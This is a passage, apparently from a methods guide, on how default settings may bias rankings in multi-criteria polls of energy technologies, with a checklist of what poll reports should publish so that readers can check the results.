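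A reader can test the effect of defaults by calculating the ranking with every button at "average" and comparing it with the published one. If the two are nearly the same, the designers' tree of criteria could have produced the result without any respondents. Schenler and colleagues came close to this test when they ranked the technologies separately for the 37 participants with equal top-level weights. The ranking resembled that of the large majority group, with less variation. The top-level defaults therefore probably did not decide the ranking, but this comparison does not test the defaults further down. Only a split-sample experiment, in which half of the respondents start with no button selected, could show how many people would have chosen "average" themselves.

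### What a poll report needs to publish

Most of these checks need more than a table of totals. Mearns and Sornette show most of their 156 average scores only as radar charts, so a reader can recalculate only a few comparisons exactly. NEEDS published its indicator values but promised participants to publish only anonymous, combined results. It also kept their personal details and weights on separate servers, which protected their privacy but left 42 people's weights without matching background forms.

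Organisers can avoid some of this conflict by asking for permission to publish individual answers before the poll starts. In a small panel, a job title and a country may be enough to identify someone, so it is safer to release the scores without them. A report that allows all the checks in this section would include:

- the full questionnaire, with its instructions, question order, default settings and any results that respondents saw while answering
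- the value of every option on every criterion, in its original units and with its source
- each respondent's scores and weights without names, in the order they arrived, including any earlier versions
- the formula and code that turn the answers into a ranking, with a worked example that readers can reproduce
- which answers came from the organisers or their colleagues
- the ranking under other weights and formulas that the organisers chose before they saw the results
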